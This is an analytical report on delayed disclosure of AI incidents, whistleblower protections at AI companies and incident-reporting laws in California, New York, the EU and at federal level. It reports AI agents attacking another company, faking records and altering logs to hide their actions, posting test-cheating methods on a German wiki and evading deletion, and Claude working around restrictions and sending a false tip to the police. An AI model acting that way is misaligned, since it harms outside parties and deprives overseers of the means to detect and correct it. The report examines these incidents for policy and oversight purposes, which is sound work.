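The agents also hid what they were doing. Investigators found that the agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and that none had alerted a human. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. If other AI systems conceal their actions like this, staff will miss some serious incidents no matter how safe they feel about reporting.

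OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents were responsible for the attack. It also let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine internal records for six days. This counts in the company's favour, but the disclosure was only partly voluntary because the victim already knew about the attack. As discussed earlier, a company gains little from hiding an incident that outsiders will almost certainly discover. In his first letter, Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, and Blumenthal's letter cites reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit.

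### The hijacked German wiki

While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, it did not publicly disclose another incident. On May 24, its agents began posting on DSEWiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts, sharing ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests.

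A volunteer or employee of the wiki seems to have been the first outsider to notice. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator spotted the posts on June 2 and removed them as spam, perhaps without knowing they were part of a larger problem. On June 19 the agents noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began saving copies under names starting with "ZZZ".

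The public learned of the episode because Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents in late August. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that nobody had tipped them off and that they had no access to OpenAI's systems. A report on September 4 published the findings and also drew on two people familiar with the matter (Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

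Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks. A month later, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) said the company had reportedly known for months. Willison's timeline is compatible with the longer estimate. The agents' activity dropped to zero on June 22, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did. But the test might have ended on its own, and a last burst of posts on July 1 and 2 suggests that nobody had fully dealt with the problem.

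According to Nolan, the unnamed employees also said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Both could be true, because the denial covered only lawyers. The employees' account is the closest thing in the 2026 record to direct evidence that staff knew about an incident and felt unable to report it. But it is anonymous, and it doesn't show what the employees thought would happen if they disobeyed.

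OpenAI said the incident was a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It added that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, and it promised to publish a reporting framework. The lack of a standard is a problem, and companies cannot publish every odd thing a model does in testing. Stan, however, argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk, such as its Astra model's tendency to evade oversight, while withholding specific instances.

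Two other facts make it harder to believe that OpenAI didn't think the incident worth reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer, although Casar's follow-up letter mentions a footnote in the company's reply about earlier activity in May. OpenAI also sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI sent it before September 4, the company considered the incident serious enough to report to a regulator but kept it from everyone else. If the report came later, OpenAI may have sent it because the incident had been exposed.

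### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

OpenAI first explained the firings by saying that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8, the researchers published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and gave more details on social media. The table shows what they say OpenAI told them and how they respond.

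| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
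| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang's case is the most relevant to incident reporting. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is the whole story, she promptly reported her own small mistake and lost her job over it, as RaDonda Vaught did after reporting a far graver one. But OpenAI has not confirmed her account and maintains that each of the three broke its rules more than once.

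Most of the letter is about OpenAI's future conduct. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They deny being the source of a September article about Astra's design, and say they have heard rumours about a shared board-level memo that nobody raised with them. They also warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

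OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had dismissed the three researchers "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI rejected the accusation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company states that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator and that it remains committed to bringing in evaluators. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

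### What nobody outside OpenAI knows about the dismissals

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers shared, who received it or which rules they broke. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face when it spoke to Forlini. METR declined to comment to NPR. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company would have good reason to protect such information, especially a company that attackers want to breach.

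The two sides may disagree mainly about whether the rules allowed what the researchers did. The researchers do not deny having extensive contact with outsiders. They write that they do not "believe" they went beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that OpenAI was developing policies for the investigation "in real time". It is quite possible that they shared something OpenAI considered off limits and honestly thought they were allowed to. It is also possible that OpenAI looked for a breach because it disliked their contacts, or that the researchers broke a clear rule, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

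Nobody has shown that the three disclosed a hidden incident, so it would be premature to call the firings retaliation, although Casar wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who knows of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on October 31 to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

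The dismissals could frighten staff even if they were justified. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". A just culture depends on people knowing in advance which conduct the organisation will punish. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on contact with outside groups, without revealing anything confidential about the three people it dismissed. The claim that staff are now afraid comes mainly from those dismissed, who made it a week after they left. Like the predictions that followed Vaught's conviction, it is plausible but unmeasured.

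The dismissals came more than two months after the Hugging Face attack and almost four weeks after the public learned about the wiki, so they cannot have delayed either disclosure. They could suppress only reports of later incidents.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

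The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that in the weeks before the July attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The complaint attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

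The state made these claims in a lawsuit "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without a definition of loss of control. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have and a swarm that attacked another company could each count as one.

If the figure is roughly right, the reports stopped when OpenAI decided what to hand over, which is the subject of the state's complaint. OpenAI could admit to 80 incidents only if it had some record of them, so somebody had noticed and logged them or had reconstructed them later. An engineer's fear of her manager explains little about the company's decision on what to disclose. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit have strong reasons to limit what they release, as they do after cyberattacks, and by October OpenAI also faced an FTC investigation.

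### Claude's false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

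In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so the police did not act on it. That October, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and Fortune and The Business Times covered the aftermath.

The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If Anthropic took seven weeks to find the tip and one to report it, better monitoring would have removed most of the delay. If it found the tip in a day and spent two months deciding what to do, the company was withholding it. Anthropic's decision to publish the wider report and suspend internet access makes slow detection the more likely explanation, though a company might do the same to limit the damage from a story it expected to come out.

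### Google, Meta and xAI

The record at other companies is mostly about different kinds of complaint. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, keeps a record of whistleblowing cases as part of an index that rates AI companies on safety. Its entries run to late 2025:

- **Google DeepMind:** The institute describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees with ethical or scientific objections, including several prominent dismissals that the company often presented as security or academic disputes. In a newer case, a former director at Google Cloud alleged retaliation for reporting a supervisor's misconduct, such as being drunk at work.
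- **Meta:** The US labour board ruled that some of its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, faced a fine of $50,000 each time she breached an order not to disparage the company, according to a British member of parliament. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.
- **xAI:** In July 2025, anonymous insiders leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train the Grok model. By late 2025, the company had not responded publicly.

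The recent cases show that staff at Google and Meta have had reasons to expect trouble after a dispute. At xAI, the insiders spoke to the press anonymously, the route one of Wilson's respondents thought might work best. None of these cases concerned an AI system that had harmed someone outside the company, so they can't show whether these companies disclose AI incidents promptly.

An empty entry in the index is weak evidence that a company treats its staff well. The institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI between its summer and late 2025 editions. That could mean the companies treated staff well, nobody raised anything difficult, or people who faced retaliation signed an agreement and kept quiet. The index also lists no whistleblowers at DeepSeek or Z.ai, two Chinese developers, but few people would conclude that their staff feel freer to speak than Google's.

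### Signs that AI staff are not very afraid

Many AI employees have criticised their industry under their own names. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 of them signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of AI development (OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development*). According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who later warned publicly about AI.

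Signing a petition takes much less courage than reporting an incident. The signatories did not accuse a particular manager or reveal anything confidential, and each signed alongside hundreds of colleagues. Some executives at the leading AI companies have also called for slower development, so signing did not necessarily put employees at odds with their bosses. By contrast, the OpenAI employees who talked about the wiki did so anonymously. An engineer who signed the petition might still keep quiet about an incident that her own team had caused.

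AI researchers can also find new jobs more easily than most whistleblowers. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI hired Barret Zoph as soon as the startup Thinking Machines fired him. An OpenAI executive dismissed reports that he had been accused of unethical conduct, telling staff, "We do not share these concerns". His case is weak evidence about whistleblowers, though, because OpenAI had been working on the hire for several weeks before he was fired, and the dispute was not about reporting an incident. A rival may be happy to hire someone who left a competitor on bad terms, but less willing to hire someone who might later report the rival too.

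The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had previously worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI safety institute and Apollo Research, a safety group, so they too have skills other employers want. If an engineer can replace her salary within a month, her L may be $50,000 rather than the $400,000 in the original example. With the same chances of punishment, the threshold for reporting falls from $84,000 to $10,500. If she would also forfeit $2 million in shares, however, L rises to $2,050,000 and the threshold to about $430,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's old exit agreements mattered even to people with plenty of job offers.

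Staff who speak out may also lose influence that a new job cannot replace. In 2024 Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI had written a report for the US State Department, described conversations with worried staff at AI companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke out publicly. Someone who joined a company to make its models safer may stay silent about one incident to keep a say over the next model, and neither higher pay elsewhere nor a whistleblower award would make up for losing that say.

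### Why each disclosure came late

The table gives the most likely cause of each delay and the next most plausible explanation. By early October, OpenAI had also reviewed its agents' actions from previous months and alerted more than 100 organisations to unwanted activity by those agents. The table includes these notices.

| Incident | Likeliest cause of delay | Next most plausible |
|---|---|---|
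| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Not noticed for days | Staff saw earlier warnings but did not think them serious |
| Agent activity affecting more than 100 organisations | Not noticed until OpenAI reviewed its agents' actions | Withheld while the company decided whom to tell |
| The German wiki | Withheld by decision | Not thought reportable, as OpenAI maintains |
| More than 80 alleged losses of control | Withheld by decision, if the state is right | Many not thought reportable |
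| Claude's false police tip | Not noticed | Withheld for part of the two months |

Staff fear is not the most likely cause of any of these delays. It may have helped to prolong the delay in disclosing the wiki incident, since several employees apparently knew about it and nobody told the public for weeks. If executives did press them to keep quiet, then the executives decided to withhold the incident and fear made the employees comply. The Bitdefender surveys of security staff left open the same possibility.

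The list is also biased against the fear explanation because it contains only incidents that outsiders found or the company itself investigated. If an engineer noticed an incident and was too frightened to tell anyone, it isn't in the table. In some of the delays classed as "not noticed", someone may have noticed and hesitated, perhaps over the security flags of June 27 and July 5. Interviews with the staff who handled those alerts, under a promise that OpenAI would not punish them, would reveal more about fear than anything the company has published.

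Protecting staff would probably have made the biggest difference in the wiki case. People inside OpenAI knew enough to confirm the story to a journalist, but it came out only after two outsiders found the posts. An employee who felt safe telling a regulator could have revealed it weeks earlier, and perhaps before the attack on Hugging Face if somebody already understood in June what the agents were doing.

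## What AI incident laws require of companies and offer their staff

An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell a regulator about the German wiki in June 2026 would first have needed to find a law that protected her. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, was aimed at companies like OpenAI. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents to the state and forbids them from punishing some employees for speaking up. Both provisions are narrow. They probably wouldn't help the engineer in the prescription case, because a company that sells an agent to clinics has usually built it on another company's model.

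### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

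- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

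A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

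Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harming people or property. Late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The law therefore mostly doesn't cover near misses, the kind of event that pilots report to NASA by the thousand.

This is probably why the Hugging Face attack did not count. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, since the agents faked records and tried to alter logs. But they did so during a test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the exception for evaluations applied. An opposing lawyer could answer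 that OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

### Deadlines, fines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must include the incident's date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

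SB 53's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so it does nothing about slow detection, and a company that monitors its models less closely will have fewer deadlines to meet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives dates for Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay was slow detection. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic could probably have met the deadline even though the police waited more than two months.

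The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report but face no fine under the act if they don't. A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent. In the earlier example, where a company would lose $20 million if an incident became public, the fine makes silence cost more than disclosure only if the chance of exposure is above 95% (20 ÷ 21). A company that also lied about its handling of catastrophic risk could face a second fine, because SB 53 separately prohibits materially false statements on that subject.

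The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one of the reports from employees, both without naming the companies. The first incident summary may be very short, and an empty one would be hard to interpret because the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify.

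Anyone may report a critical safety incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies and members of the public can file confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The protections against retaliation cover far fewer people than a developer employs. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone on a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices strange traffic might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,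 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. She may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. An employee who used that office's public portal would have to rely on an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects employees generally but only when they report a violation of the law.

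Within these limits, the protection is fairly strong. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, once a covered employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must justify dismissing her. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment will frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, which avoids some of the delay that weakens other retaliation laws. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees, but the law offers no award for the information itself.

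SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures. Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows why the ban was needed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024.

Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. Most of the Australian doctors and nurses in the survey above got less feedback than that from their hospitals. The company must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This could alert the board if executives had told staff to hide an incident.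 The channel would be less reassuring to an engineer on a team of three, whose colleagues could easily guess who had written the report.

### If an agent escapes and harms nobody

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer finds that an agent left its test environment over a weekend, visited a few public websites and did no damage. She thinks the state should know.

Her company probably has no duty to report it. The agent harmed nobody and damaged nothing, so only the deception category could apply. There was no deception if the agent simply found an open connection and used it. If it edited its logs to hide this, there was, but the company would first decide for itself whether the evaluation exception applied and whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Those decisions would fall largely to the same lawyers and executives who have reasons to prefer silence.

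If she works on the safety team, the law probably covers her, but she still needs reasonable cause to believe there is a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One agent reading public websites may not meet that standard. She could argue that the next agent might attack a hospital, which a court might find either reasonable or speculative. The court would not decide until after she had reported the incident and lost her job.

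For an employee, reporting a violation of SB 53 might be safer than reporting a danger. The act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If a company promised in its framework to keep test agents off the internet and failed to, it may have broken the law even if it had no duty to report that an agent escaped. An employee could then report the violation, and section 1102.5 would protect her even if she was not a covered employee. Her protection may therefore depend on how specific the company's published promises are, and a company that wants to avoid such reports can make its promises vaguer.

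If she set up the test herself, SB 53 would still let the company punish her for the mistake that allowed the escape, though not for disclosing it. RaDonda Vaught's hospital could have made the same distinction between her error and her report of it. The EU's aviation rules protect staff more, because they also restrict how an employer may use what someone admits in a report.

In the model from the first section, SB 53 lowers p_r, her chance of being punished for reporting, if she works on safety and the danger is great. It hardly changes p_s, her chance of being punished for staying silent, because any fine falls on the company, and in this case there would be no fine.

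### Telling an outside safety group

She might prefer to tell an organisation like METR, whose researchers would understand the logs better than most government lawyers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI knows of no law that protects such disclosures. SB 53 doesn't protect them, because METR is not a public authority, her manager or a fellow employee. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover them either. Her company can permit her to talk to METR, but permission is weaker than a legal right, and the two sides may later disagree about what it covered, as OpenAI and the researchers did.

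Bullock has also defended limits on who may receive a protected disclosure. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that a proposed federal law, which is restricted to government and internal channels, would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They call this restriction sensible because a very broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. That is a good argument against protecting disclosures to just anyone, but it is less convincing for disclosures to an evaluator that already has a confidentiality agreement with the company. A law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 will let California certify independent organisations to assess AI models, so the state could add them to the list of protected recipients.

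### Proposals to change SB 53

Several people now want SB 53 to cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, made one of the first proposals. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

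That definition would include the Hugging Face attack. It would probably exclude the German wiki, where anyone could post, as well as Claude's false police tip and the agent that spent a weekend on public websites. OpenAI published its proposal two weeks before the public learned about the wiki.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which he thinks Newsom should have signed instead of vetoing in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and undergo annual outside audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Audits might reveal incidents that staff had been too afraid to report or that nobody had noticed, though a yearly audit could be months too late.

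Newsom has moved closer to Wiener's position. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials whether critical safety incidents should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent ones. The officials' recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

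*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law meant to produce evidence has fallen short if it misses an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes the most detailed proposals. It recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which data developers must keep. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that state laws require reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must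 preserve. If a company deletes its logs, an engineer who disputes its account has no records to support her own.

These proposals would mostly change what companies must do, and none of GovAI's seven recommendations would widen the definition of a covered employee. But I think redefining an incident to broaden the duty to report would indirectly help frightened staff more than it might seem. Hiding the weekend escape would become a violation, and section 1102.5 would then protect anyone at the company who reported the violation to the state.

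Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date, so a change passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, its scope is largely identical to SB 53's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the two laws still differ on how quickly companies must report and how they define harm. New York gives companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53. New York's fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what an earlier version proposed.

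The shorter deadline leaves lawyers less time to soften an account, but reports may also be wrong because the investigation has barely begun. New York has also put more effort into enforcement. A new AI office within its financial regulator will write rules on incident reporting, charge fees and publish an annual report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An office that deals with AI companies all year may be better placed to follow up a vague report than one that mainly handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes.

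Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states because all have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Older laws may protect employees in New York and Illinois better than the new ones do. LawAI reports that Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or illegal, and the employee doesn't have to work on safety. Sayidali and colleagues say that New York's law also covers more than reports of illegal conduct. An engineer in Chicago who reported the weekend escape might therefore have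 a better case than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

All three frontier laws leave out most of the companies that use AI. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that covers more than the regulation does. They cite University of Toronto research in which publicly available models, small enough to run locally, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Frontier developers might not know if someone released such a worm.

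### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because Article 73 applies based on what a system is used for rather than how much computation went into it, it covers many small companies that SB 53 does not. Providers of AI medical devices, however, mostly report under separate EU rules.

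In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This would in effect delay incident reporting as well.

A separate part of the act covers the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI's. Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI, though California officials did not think the company had to report it to them. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

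Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the act. The directive protects contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. They can go straight to an authority, and in limited cases to the press, such as when the authority has failed to act. If an employer takes action against them after they report, it has to justify that action. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, but the directive did not protect people who reported AI Act violations until August 2026.

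While California was still planning its law, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for whistleblower protections, argued that the state's proposals fell short of international standards that already bound most AI companies elsewhere. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because European law protects people who report breaches of the law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may be no better protected in Europe than in California.

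### What the federal government has proposed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close that gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who tell the government or their own company about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. It would also protect people who report security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model. Employees could not sign these rights away.

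In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it was not yet law when they wrote in August. The original bill had bipartisan support, and Bullock and Arnold had thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but it had not passed by then either.

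The White House has focused on companies. Its AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than California's. It covers an agent whose significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The weekend escape could easily qualify. The guidance also covers near misses, but companies can ignore it, and it gives their staff no protection.

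SB 53 can make federal guidance binding. California may accept a federal standard in place of its own if that standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard would then violate California law if it failed to meet that standard. But few developers are likely to choose a stricter rule.

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might find an incident that staff were afraid to report, but nothing due by either deadline protects those staff.

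The table compares the main regimes. The last column shows how likely exposure must be before reporting costs less than silence for a company that would lose $20 million from disclosure. It assumes the maximum fine and, for the EU, annual turnover of $20 billion.

| Regime | Who must report | Whose disclosures the law protects | Maximum fine for silence | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
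| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Staff who handle critical-incident risk; others only if they report a violation | $1 million | 95% |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Employees under the state's general whistleblower law | $1 million, then $3 million | 95%, then 87% |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Workers, contractors and former staff who report a violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% |
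| Federal whistleblower bill | Nobody | Employees who report a danger, and contractors in the defence-bill version | None | – |
| Federal guidance and White House accord | Nobody, by law | Nobody | None | – |

European regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expected a fine of $20 million, a thirtieth of the maximum, the chance of exposure would have to be 50%.

### When a company's honesty becomes evidence

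None of these regimes offers companies anything like the FAA's waiver for pilots. California keeps incident reports from the public, but its law doesn't stop the attorney general from using one in a lawsuit. Hoefer explains that a good report would state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want that information. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the danger more vivid to any company deciding how much to write.

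The engineer has less to fear from the state, because the fines fall on the company. But she could become a witness against her employer or be named in connection with the decision that went wrong. An employer that expects a lawsuit also has more reason to resent the person whose report led to it.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and frank reports. The pending federal rules on cyberattacks could serve as a model, but they protect only the organisation. An AI version would also need to stop the employer from using the report against the engineer involved.

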